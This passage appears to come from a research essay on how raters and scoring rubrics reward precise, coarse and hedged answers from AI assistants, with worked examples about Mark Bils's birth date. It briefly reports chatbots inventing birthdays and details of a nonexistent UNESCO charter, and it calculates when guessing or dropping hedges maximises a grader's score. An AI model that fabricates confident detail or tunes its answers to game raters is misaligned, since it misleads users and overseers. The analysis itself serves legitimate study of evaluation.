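Most answers are not numerical ranges, and the graded score that Yona and colleagues use, GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), also covers names and places. A correct answer at level $i$ scores $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, while "I don't know" and wrong answers both score zero. They report accuracy separately, as the share of attempted answers that match at any level.

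Suppose that an assistant has a 0.3 chance of getting Mark Bils's full date of birth right and a 0.9 chance of getting the year right. With date, month and year as the levels, and nothing for a wrong date, the full date is worth 0.3 on average and the year $0.9e^{-2\lambda}$. The date is the better answer only if

$$0.3 > 0.9e^{-2\lambda}, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$$

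With $\lambda = 0.1$, the year easily outscores the more precise answer, by 0.74 to 0.30. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it barely does, by 0.33 to 0.30, and with $\lambda = 1$ it scores lower, by 0.12 to 0.30. Near the value of $\lambda$ at which the two tie, "December 1958" would outscore both if it had more than a 0.52 chance of being right.

The result also depends on how many levels someone has listed. If the list goes straight from date to year, the year moves up to the second level and the threshold doubles to 1.1, although neither answer has changed.

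The assumption that a wrong date is worth nothing matters even more. Yona and colleagues count a reply as a match if it shares enough words with a correct answer, and "22 March 1958" shares a word with "1958". If the threshold for a match were low enough, a wrong date in the right year would earn the same credit as the year alone. The full date would then be worth at least $0.3 + 0.6e^{-2\lambda}$ on average, which is more than the $0.9e^{-2\lambda}$ for the year alone whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, so an assistant would never have a reason to leave out the day. A rater who sees a wrong day in the right year as nearly correct is in effect scoring this way.

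The measure can also give coarse answers too much credit. For the question of who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the list runs from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" to "a playwright". "A playwright" earns as much as "1958" does for Bils, but anyone who knows that the work is a play could have given that answer. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that coarse answers are easier to guess. Someone who guesses from a Russian-sounding name that a person was born in Russia will often be right without knowing anything else about them.

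### The value to someone who acts on the answer

Suppose an answer gives Bils's date of birth as "22 March 1958", and the year is right but the day is wrong. Someone who wants to send him a birthday card needs the correct day, so "1958" wouldn't help. Someone who wants to know roughly how old he is needs only the year, so either answer works. But an editor who prints the full date publishes an error that "1958" would have avoided.

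To compare such cases, let a correct precise answer be worth $b$ to the user and a correct coarse one $c$, and let a wrong answer of either kind cost $h$. If the chances of being right are $p$ and $q$, the precise answer is better when

$$p(b+h) > q(c+h)$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, the precise answer is better only if $b$ is more than $3c + 2h$. The penalty for a mistake counts against the precise answer because that answer is wrong more often. In the third experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, the better-paid questions had $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and $h = 1$, so with these probabilities the two answers would have had the same expected payoff.

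The GRANOLA score has no equivalent of $h$, so a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know" and guessing can only help. This suits a quiz better than a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer can cause harm.

Of the four standards, this one comes closest to what an assistant is for, but it is also the hardest for a rater to apply. A rater can't tell from the question "When was Mark Bils born?" whether a friend or an editor is asking, so two raters can imagine different users and correctly choose different answers.

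### Guessing as a trade-off

Dorst and Mandelkern ask what makes a guess good from the speaker's point of view. In their example, Latif has offers from four law schools. Judging by past students, there is a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is odd, although at 62% it is much more likely to be true than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, although it is slightly more likely than "Yale or Harvard".

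They explain this by supposing that people maximise

$$P \times J^{Q}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the guess is true and $Q$ is the share of possible answers it rules out. $J$ is how much the guesser values informativeness, and is at least 1. A false guess is worth nothing. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so it is worth $0.38 \times J^{3/4}$, and "Yale or Harvard" is worth $0.68 \times J^{1/2}$. The single school is the best guess if $J$ is above 10.25, and the pair is best if $J$ is between 2.80 and 10.25. Below that it is better to name three schools, or all four. "Not Yale" is never best, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is more likely.

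In *Experimenting With Guesses* (2025), the psychologist Tadeg Quillien and two colleagues tested the theory by showing people a box of coloured balls and asking them to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. People could name as many colours as they liked. The theory fitted their guesses well overall. It failed for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth. The theory predicted that most people would name two colours, but most named one or three, apparently because they didn't want to choose between the two colours that tied. Dorst and Mandelkern had already noticed this tendency and needed an extra principle to explain it. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) offers a simpler account that keeps the trade-off without calculating an expected value.

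The theory is a very permissive standard for raters. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of $J$ from 1 upwards, so "Yale", "Yale or Harvard" and "one of those four" can all be reasonable guesses for someone with the same information. They rule out a guess like "Harvard", which is less likely than "Yale" and no more precise, but they do not say how coarse a guess should be. A developer would have to decide what $J$ ought to be before using the formula to show that raters favour coarse answers too little.

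Fine detail also adds very little to the score under this formula. If Bils could have been born on any of the 36,500 days in a century, "1958" rules out 99% of them and a full date rules out 99.997%. With the same chances as before, 0.9 for the year and 0.3 for the date, the date is the better guess only if $J$ exceeds about $10^{48}$. By the GRANOLA measure, a $\lambda$ of 0.55 was enough. People who give or prefer exact dates at these odds are either making a mistake or measuring informativeness differently, perhaps by the logarithm of the width, as Yaniv and Foster do.

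### Is it a mistake to prefer the more detailed answer?

Dorst and Mandelkern use their theory to defend the conjunction fallacy, a choice that psychologists usually treat as an error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of participants chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters face a similar choice when one response is coarse and the other adds a plausible detail.

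Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which makes four possibilities. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. If people think that Linda is 80% likely to be a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the detailed answer is the better guess whenever

$$0.8 \times J^{3/4} > J^{1/2}, \quad\text{or}\quad J > 2.44$$

This is a much lower value than "Yale" requires. Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people rank the two statements by how good they are as guesses, even when asked about probability.

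The theory implies that the fallacy becomes more common as the extra detail becomes more likely. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment by Tentori and Crupi in which a man named Mark held some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets he held, the more people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist".

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a chapter that reviews more than thirty years of studies, argues that the fallacy is a real error and that probability does not drive it. In one experiment, people were told that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked which statement was most probable, that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. They thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music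 lessons, but 83% of those who committed the fallacy chose the statement with music lessons. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula predicts that they would choose the one with the umbrella, if both details are equally informative.

They suspect that an umbrella is irrelevant to any question about O. Later experiments partly support this. When researchers made such likely details relevant to the conversation, the fallacy became about as common as in cases like the music lessons. If raters behave similarly, they will be drawn to details that fit the topic, whether or not those details are the most likely to be right.

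Betting is a stricter test, because a bet pays only if the statement is true and pays nothing extra if it is informative. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson found in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* that people still frequently valued a bet on two events above a bet on one of them, even though the wording discouraged misreadings. Payment reduced the share of people who committed the conjunction fallacy from 58% to 33% in Charness, Karni and Levin's *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (2010), according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018).

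Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people bet this way and can lose money by doing so. They reply that in everyday speech "What's most likely?" is a request for a guess, so people have little practice in judging probability separately. They quote a student who shouted "You just asked for my opinion!" when Kahneman told his class that they had broken a rule of logic. But Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes Tversky and Kahneman on 24 physicians who had made the same error about patients' symptoms. The physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

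The betting results are strong evidence that some of these choices are mistakes by people's own standards. The drop when money is at stake suggests that others come from answering a different question. Whether a rater's preference for detail is a mistake therefore depends a lot on the instructions. Preferring a response that makes the same claim as another and adds a detail is an error if raters are asked which is more likely to be correct, whatever they believe about the detail, but it may be reasonable if they are asked which is better. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, raters who are asked the first question will tend to answer the second, so their accuracy ratings will include some credit for detail.

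### Judging the outcome or the decision

A rater who knows the truth can judge an answer by how it turned out or by how sensible it was given what its author knew. Dorst and Mandelkern call these the actual value and the expected value of a guess. If Latif goes to Stanford, the guesses "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" both have an actual value of zero, although one may have had a higher expected value.

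Their formula scores answers by outcome and ranks a true answer above a false one at any value of $J$, so "50–300", which contains the true value, beats "140–150", which narrowly misses it. The order could be reversed if answers were ranked by what the two estimators probably knew, since a narrow miss suggests some knowledge and "50–300" suggests almost none.

Raters usually cannot see whether an assistant had good grounds for its answer. ChatGPT's three replies about Bils, taken together, suggest that it had good grounds only for the year, but a rater who sees only one of them cannot tell that. If the model had answered 1 December, a rater checking it against a reference would have marked it as the best possible answer, although it would have been a lucky guess.

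If raters gave each answer its actual value, the average over many questions would approach the expected value, and training on it would favour the right grain size. But a preference pair records only which answer won, not by how much. Take 100 questions on which, as before, the date is right 30 times and the year 90 times, and set $\lambda = 1$. The date has the higher average value, 0.30 against 0.12, but it wins only the 30 comparisons in which it is right. The year wins 60, and both are wrong in the other 10. Raters who applied the standard perfectly would therefore still produce labels that favour the year by two to one.

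The labels can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose the date is right 60 times out of 100, the year is right 99 times, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The year is then worth more on average (0.81 against 0.60), but the date wins 60 comparisons and the year wins only 39.

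## What do raters reward when they cannot check the answer?

The calculations so far assume that raters know which answers are right. A rater who has never heard of Mark Bils can see that "22 March 1958" is more detailed than "1958", but not that the day is wrong, so he has to judge the answers by how they look. Detail is a reasonable clue, because people who know a date usually give it and people who don't are usually vaguer.

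### Precision as a sign of knowledge

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker knows Bils's date of birth. People who know it give the exact date 90% of the time, and people who don't know it guess an exact date 30% of the time. Otherwise they give only the year. When the listener hears an exact date, the chance that the speaker knows rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3}=0.75$$

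When a listener hears only the year, the chance that the speaker knows the exact date falls to 12.5%, because 10% of those who know it and 70% of those who don't would answer that way. But if everyone gives an exact date whether or not they know it, hearing one leaves the chance at 50%.

This reasoning is sound, but it can mislead a listener who has the wrong accuracy rates in mind. The earlier assistant gets dates right 30% of the time and years right 90% of the time, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the GRANOLA score favours the year by 0.74 to 0.30. A rater who applies the same standard but thinks the date has a 75% chance of being right will value it at 0.75 and narrowly prefer it.

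The clue also works differently when both responses in a preference pair come from the same model, because both then draw on the same knowledge. A model that knew the date would rarely leave it out, so a rater who sees one exact date and one bare year should become more doubtful that the model knows it. With the rates above, the odds that it does are $0.9 \times 0.1$ to $0.3 \times 0.7$, a probability of 30%. A rater who looked only at the response with the exact date would put the probability at 75%.

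Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, measured how strongly precision correlates with accuracy. Forty people read 40 facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero, and then answered questions on 20 of them from memory. The researchers treated answers ending in more zeros as less precise. For 29 of the 40 people, the more precise answers tended to be more accurate, but the average correlation was only 0.22.

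Seven people gave every answer to the last digit. Their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these people made up the final digits when they were unsure of them. The group is small, but a listener who took precision as a sign of knowledge would have trusted them most. ChatGPT 3.5 did something similar when it gave three different birthdays for Bils.

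### Do precise numbers make advisers more convincing?

The psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed volunteers answers to geography questions, supposedly from other people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the volunteers thought people who gave more digits, such as "20.85 miles" instead of "21 miles", were more confident.

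In a second experiment, people guessed the prices of items with help from an audience, as on the television show *The Price Is Right*. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that there were 163 players. Some audience members suggested round prices such as $60, and others suggested precise ones such as $63. When the players chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred the people who had suggested precise prices.

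In a preregistered experiment with 195 participants, Schultze and Loschelder (2020, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*) tested whether people also follow precise advice more. The results favoured a steady but not strong rise in advice taking as precision increased, rather than very precise advice backfiring. Participants who thought better of the advice also followed it more, and this statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The researchers did not vary perceived quality directly, so they cannot show that it was the cause.

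The effect may depend on who is speaking. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked them to estimate what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed $8.20 below a round price of $30, but only $4.70 below a precise price of $29.75. When a computer program gave the same figures as an average of several shops' prices, the gaps were $7.60 and $8.10, and precision made no reliable difference. Zhang and Schwarz explain that people expect a human speaker, but not a program, to choose a suitable level of precision.

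It is hard to say whether an assistant is more like a person or the price calculator. It is a program, but it writes in sentences and can answer with either "1958" or "1 December 1958", whereas the calculator only reported an average. If raters see an assistant's level of detail as a choice, they may take a detailed answer as a sign of knowledge, as they would with a person.

Precision also has to be relevant to the question to influence people's answers. In another of the 2013 experiments, people learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% gave a higher estimate for the player ranked eighth (47.3%, compared with 41.0%), but precision made no reliable difference to estimates for the player ranked 108th. Raters may likewise give little credit for exact figures that are irrelevant to the user's question.

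### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that whether advisers lose trust by admitting uncertainty depends on how they admit it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports their 11 studies, with 4,806 participants. In many of the studies, people predicted basketball or baseball games using advice based on betting markets. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

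| What the adviser did | Example | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed personal doubt | "I am not sure, but…" | lower |
| Added "probably" | "will probably win" | lower |
| Gave a range | "between 197 and 217 points" | no lower |
| Compared the two teams | "more likely to win" | no lower |
| Gave a probability | "a 57% chance" | higher |

People marked down the first two, which are hedges, but not the range, which is a coarse answer. This is direct evidence that a dislike of hedging need not extend to coarse answers.

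Other participants had to choose between two advisers, one who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance of winning. The 2022 blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* quotes figures showing that 82.4% chose the second adviser when that adviser gave the approximate chance, and 16.2% did when that adviser made the flat prediction.

About five in six people therefore chose the adviser who admitted uncertainty, whichever position that adviser was in.

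Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether adding a range to a best guess makes people more likely to follow it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People made a prediction, saw a best guess that usually came from a statistical model, and in most of the studies chose which of the two to submit for a cash bonus. For an American football game, some saw only the model's prediction of 45 total points. Others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In the ten studies on sports, adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The effect was positive in nine of the ten and statistically significant in five.

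Participants in the 2023 studies got the range as well as the best guess. The equivalent for Bils would be "my best guess is 1 December 1958, and I'm 95% sure of the year", which is more informative than the date alone. The studies therefore show that people accept a statement of uncertainty beside a precise answer. They don't show that people would accept a coarse answer instead.

Gaertig and Simmons also review contrary findings. Radzevick and Moore found in 2011 that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. Other studies found that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they cannot easily check the advisers' accuracy. Raters who don't check answers also don't know how accurate those answers are.

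The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, a 2023 conference talk by Rude, Fox and Hershfield, distinguishes facts that someone could know from events that depend on chance. One of their studies had 199 participants and took place on the day of a basketball final. Some participants judged five people who had watched the previous game and reported its total score, with answers ranging from the correct "203" to "140 to 260". Others judged five people who gave the same answers as predictions for that night's game. Participants who judged reports thought better of people who gave narrower answers, while those who judged predictions preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

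Gaertig and Simmons mostly studied future events, and people may be less tolerant of ranges when they ask an assistant about a settled fact. An exact prediction of the score of tonight's game may look like bluster because nobody can know it yet. But someone can know a date of birth exactly, so a rough answer suggests that the speaker doesn't.

### Assertive and cautious AI text

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of how style affects people's judgments of AI text. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They recruited paid raters online, with separate groups to score quality and to look for errors.

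In one experiment, a group of raters scored 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same responses for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the second group had spotted them. The raters scoring quality may have missed these errors or not cared much about them.

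Hosking and colleagues tested raters' attention by including some responses that a model had written to a different request. Raters scored these lower than the response beside them more than 97% of the time. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression of a response, which then influences how they judge each type of error.

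In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models instructions that raters could not see. Some told the models to write assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they were unfamiliar with it. Others asked for simple or complex language. The five models produced 1,500 responses. Separate groups of raters scored the responses for quality, marked their errors, and judged how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

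| Version | Responses with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters thought the cautious responses contained the most errors and the assertive ones the fewest, while the researchers found the opposite. Raters found about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive responses, and more than half as many in cautious ones. The table leaves out refusals, which made up 3.5% of ordinary responses and 24% of cautious ones.

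The researchers divided their 300 responses among five versions, so each had about 60 before they removed refusals. The 12.5% is consistent with 6 errors in 48 responses, and the 24.6% with 14 in 57. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. The evidence that raters missed most of the errors in assertive responses is much stronger, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

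Complex language did not have the same effect. Raters found factual errors in fewer of the complex responses than the simply worded ones (4.4% against 5.1%), and so did the researchers (18.6% against 25.0%).

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. This does not show that assertiveness made raters like a response, because good responses may also come across as more assertive. Raters were also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a response can be persuasive because it is good.

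The cautious and assertive responses also differed in content. When asked for instructions on making sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a cautious response that claimed little knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The assertive response gave a recipe with a litre of gin and half a cup each of sloes, sugar and water. A rater who preferred the recipe might have liked its tone, its exact quantities or the fact that it answered the question. The experiment is good evidence that style affects how many errors people notice, but it cannot show how they treat a coarse answer stated confidently.

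The researchers noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A model can avoid errors this way without making any single claim less precise.

Hosking and colleagues also compared models and found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Command 52B was the least assertive. Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores, but without the kind of reinforcement learning used for Llama 2. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness more than quality. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF because the models came from different developers and differed in size and training.

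### Dense answers and unverified references

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people judge longer answers from newer chatbots. Three evaluators assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat to a total of 23 questions over three rounds. Two analysts assessed the answers independently and then examined the evaluators' scores and comments. All five were academic researchers in communication technologies and related fields.

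The evaluators tended to reward dense answers and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One evaluator complained that an answer was too brief, although the analysts thought it was clear and complete. When the chatbot was asked which public health problem had affected the 2024 Olympics, an evaluator objected that it had named only one.

In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist, including a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". LeChat's answer gave May 2025 as the charter's adoption date. Gemini's answer correctly stated that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, drawing on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported a problem with Gemini's answer.

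The pattern was not consistent. Evaluators sometimes criticised correct answers with credible references, and they often disagreed with one another. The study shows that experienced researchers can overlook such problems, but with only three evaluators and no controlled comparison, it cannot show how often raters in general do. It is also more about how much detail an answer gives than how fine that detail is.

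Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues that found a similar effect, in which people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

### What time, tools and expertise change

In Hosking's experiments, the raters who looked for errors were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both responses, look for seven types of error and score the quality of each response. If each response made ten factual claims, they would have had about eight seconds to check each claim, even if they did nothing else.

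People who were asked to look for errors gave quality scores that were somewhat more closely related to the errors than the scores of people who judged only quality. Raters may therefore give accuracy more weight if they have to consider it before choosing a response.

A date of birth is easier to check than a how-to guide because one search may settle it, but raters might still have to check most pairs to change which answer wins. Suppose again that the exact date is right 30 times in 100 and the year 90 times. Raters who check choose the date whenever it is right and pick at random when both answers are wrong, so they choose the date 35 times in 100. If raters who don't check choose it 75 times in 100, the year will win most comparisons only if raters check more than 62.5% of them.

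Raters may misjudge which answers need checking. If a confident tone makes an answer seem true, they will be more inclined to look up the answers that sound doubtful. They are then most likely to miss confident errors, such as a wrong date stated without a hedge.

Expertise can make people more suspicious of precision. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted, and experts can better tell when it is. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that precise anchors (numbers people see before making their own judgment) can backfire with experts.

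This helps most with figures that nobody could know so exactly, such as a forecast of economic growth to three decimal places. It helps less with Bils's birthday, since people ordinarily know birthdays to the day. An economist rating the answer may know Bils's work well but not when he was born. General research experience is not enough either, since the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* were academics who knew the purpose of the study and still missed errors.

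Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, or combining several raters' judgments carefully. Combining judgments works best when raters make different mistakes. If most of them take an exact date as a sign of knowledge, adding raters will only make the wrong answer's lead look more reliable. In their first experiment, the researchers already took the most common of four judgments of each response. They used a similar method in the second, where raters missed most of the factual errors in assertive text.

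## What do labelling instructions say about vague and uncertain answers?

Raters work from written instructions, some of which include rules for rating vague or hedged answers. A preference for exact dates in the labels may therefore come from whoever wrote the instructions rather than from the raters' own taste.

To compare instructions, take three replies to the question of when Mark Bils was born: the wrong date "22 March 1958", the correct year "1958", and the hedged but correct "I think it was 1 December 1958". Suppose for now that the rater knows the right date.

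### Early chatbots and the demand for specific replies

Around 2020, chatbot developers were worried about bland replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested Google's chatbot Meena by asking raters whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. For example, if someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that mentions Roger Federer would count as specific. The chatbot's score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

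The second question is there because a chatbot can pass the first with safe, vague replies. The researchers built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But they judged none of its replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT's combined score was higher, 51% against 35%.

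"Specific" here means fitted to the conversation, not fine-grained. "1958" directly answers the question about Bils, so both it and the hedged date should pass. The wrong date should fail both questions, because raters had to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense. However, raters agreed about specificity only 66% of the time, and a rater who took the word in its everyday sense might well fail the bare year. *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (2021) applies the same score to a question-answering system. In its example, a user asks how to protect himself from Covid-19, the chatbot replies "Be safe", and the rater should mark this "not specific". The reply would fit many conversations and also lacks detail, so raters can't tell from the example which of these makes it "not specific".

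*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) turned these questions into training data for a later Google chatbot. Raters labelled the replies in 6,400 conversations, and the developers trained the model to predict those labels and use its predictions to choose among its own candidate replies. Raters had to mark a reply as not specific if they were in doubt or found it "at all generic".

LaMDA's raters also judged whether a reply was interesting, and fine detail could improve a reply's rating on this measure. Asked how to throw a ball, a chatbot might say to pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific. Thoppilan and colleagues considered a description of the arm movements a deeper and more satisfying answer.

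The instructions for these quality ratings told raters to use common sense and did not mention looking anything up, so raters could easily have accepted "22 March 1958". The developers did ask for every factual claim to be checked with a search tool, but in a separate task with its own labels.

### Separate scores for truth and informativeness

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. They scored each answer separately for truth and informativeness, each time choosing a descriptive label with a fixed value between 0 and 1. "I have no comment" gets 1 for truth, since it asserts nothing false, but only 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer.

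The results show why truth and informativeness needed separate scores. One prompt told GPT-3 to research its answers carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Compared with the standard prompt, this raised the share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

A hedge lowers the truth score of a correct claim from 1 to 0.8 and raises that of a false claim from 0 to 0.2. For informativeness, a hedged answer gets 0.7, a short unhedged one 0.9, a partial one 0.7 and a vague one 0.2. The example of a vague answer is that voodoo dolls "have many uses", which is much emptier than "1958". No label covers an answer that is merely coarser than it could be, so an evaluator might call the year partial or vague. Multiplying the two scores, as Lin and colleagues do in one of their summary measures, gives:

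| Reply | Truth | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "22 March 1958" | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "1958", as a partial answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| "1958", as a vague answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "I think it was 1 December 1958" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

An answer that gives only the year scores higher than a hedged date if it counts as partial, but lower if it counts as vague. The label also determines what an assistant should say when it is unsure. With the usual chances of being right, 0.3 for the date and 0.9 for the year, a date given without hedging scores 0.27 on average. A hedged date scores almost the same, because the credit it gains when wrong offsets what it loses when right. The year scores 0.63 as a partial answer but 0.18 as a vague one, so if it counts as vague, the assistant does better to guess the date.

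### An exam rule against coarse answers

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, left much less room for interpretation. They collected human marks on trivia answers to compare with those of AI judges, and told their graders to mark like a teacher grading an exam. If the reference answer was "December 20", graders were to mark "December" wrong and "December 20, in Paris" right, provided that the extra information wasn't false.

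If the reference answer for Bils is "1 December 1958", then "1958" and "22 March 1958" both fail, and "1958" earns no more than "I don't know". The correct date passes even when hedged, because the guide has no rule against expressing doubt. But if the reference is only "1958", the year passes, and "22 March 1958" fails because the day and month are wrong. The person who writes the reference answer therefore decides how precise an answer must be to pass.

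The graders found the guide easy to apply, and their marks matched the majority view 98.5% of the time. AI judges were far more lenient towards imprecise answers. The researchers sorted the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model by hand and checked which errors two of the best AI judges had caught. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough. For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%.

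The judges' standard prompt did not contain the "December" rule, which may explain some of their leniency. But longer prompts, including one with the rule, only slightly improved the best judges' agreement with people. A developer who replaces human graders with an AI judge may therefore unintentionally change how coarse answers are graded.

### Rules for choosing between two responses

The guides for trivia and misconceptions served to test models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published instructions for the kind of comparison that trains a reward model. NVIDIA's raters had to judge two responses first on whether they followed the user's instructions, then on correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Three of the rules on correctness bear on precision:

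- Raters should search the internet when they are unsure whether an answer is correct.
- Incomplete answers count as less correct than complete ones.
- When a question has no definite answer, raters should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty.

Bils's date of birth is a settled fact, so adding "I think" gets no credit under the third rule. A rater who regards the year alone as incomplete should still prefer the hedged date to it, and raters should prefer the year to the wrong date. They would probably prefer "1 December 1958" without the hedge to the hedged version, because they should choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

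Raters also marked how strongly they preferred a response. They could call it "slightly better" only if both responses were equally correct. A rater who considered "1958" incomplete therefore had to mark the full, correct date as at least "better", even if the user only wanted to know roughly how old Bils was.

This affects training, because Wang and colleagues did not reduce the ratings to plain choices. Of three ways to train the reward model from scratch, the most successful was to minimise

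$$-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The full date's win over the year then counts at least twice as much as a win on a small point of style. Raters had to choose "much better" when one answer was correct and the other was not, so a rater who looks up Bils's birthday gives the year's win over the wrong date a weight of 3.

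The rules don't specify whether a correct year is an incomplete answer to "When was he born?", and raters could reasonably disagree. If they do, the pair may be left out of the reward model's training data. The researchers dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, as happens when two raters slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. They also removed pairs whose ratings were too far apart. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it can remove pairs on which raters disagree about the right level of detail.

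### A scale for honesty

*UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 in place of human raters to score responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The rubrics are still in use. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, gave them to newer AI judges and printed the honesty scale, which runs from 1 to 5:

| | Stated confidently | Stated with doubt |
|---|---|---|
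| Correct | 5 | 4 |
| Entirely wrong | 1 | 2 |

On this scale, "I don't know" gets 3 points, as does a confident answer with minor errors. The scale has no criterion for level of detail, so "1958" gets the full 5 points and the hedged date gets 4. The wrong date gets 1, or 3 if the judge considers a wrong day in the right year a minor error. The order is very different under the exam guide, where "1958" fails and the hedged date passes.

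The scale is meant to assess how well a response expresses uncertainty, but it gives an assistant little reason to hedge. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, it scores $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ on average when stated flatly and $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$ when hedged. Both averages equal 3 when $p$ is 0.5. Above that, the flat answer scores higher, and below it "I don't know" beats both, so a simple "I think" is never the best choice. A more exact statement of doubt can be, because a response can still score 5 if it makes small mistakes but indicates precisely where it might be wrong.

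With the same chances as before, the coarse answer, which gives only the year, scores highest, with an average of 4.6 points. "I don't know" averages 3, the hedged date 2.6, and the date stated without a hedge 2.2.

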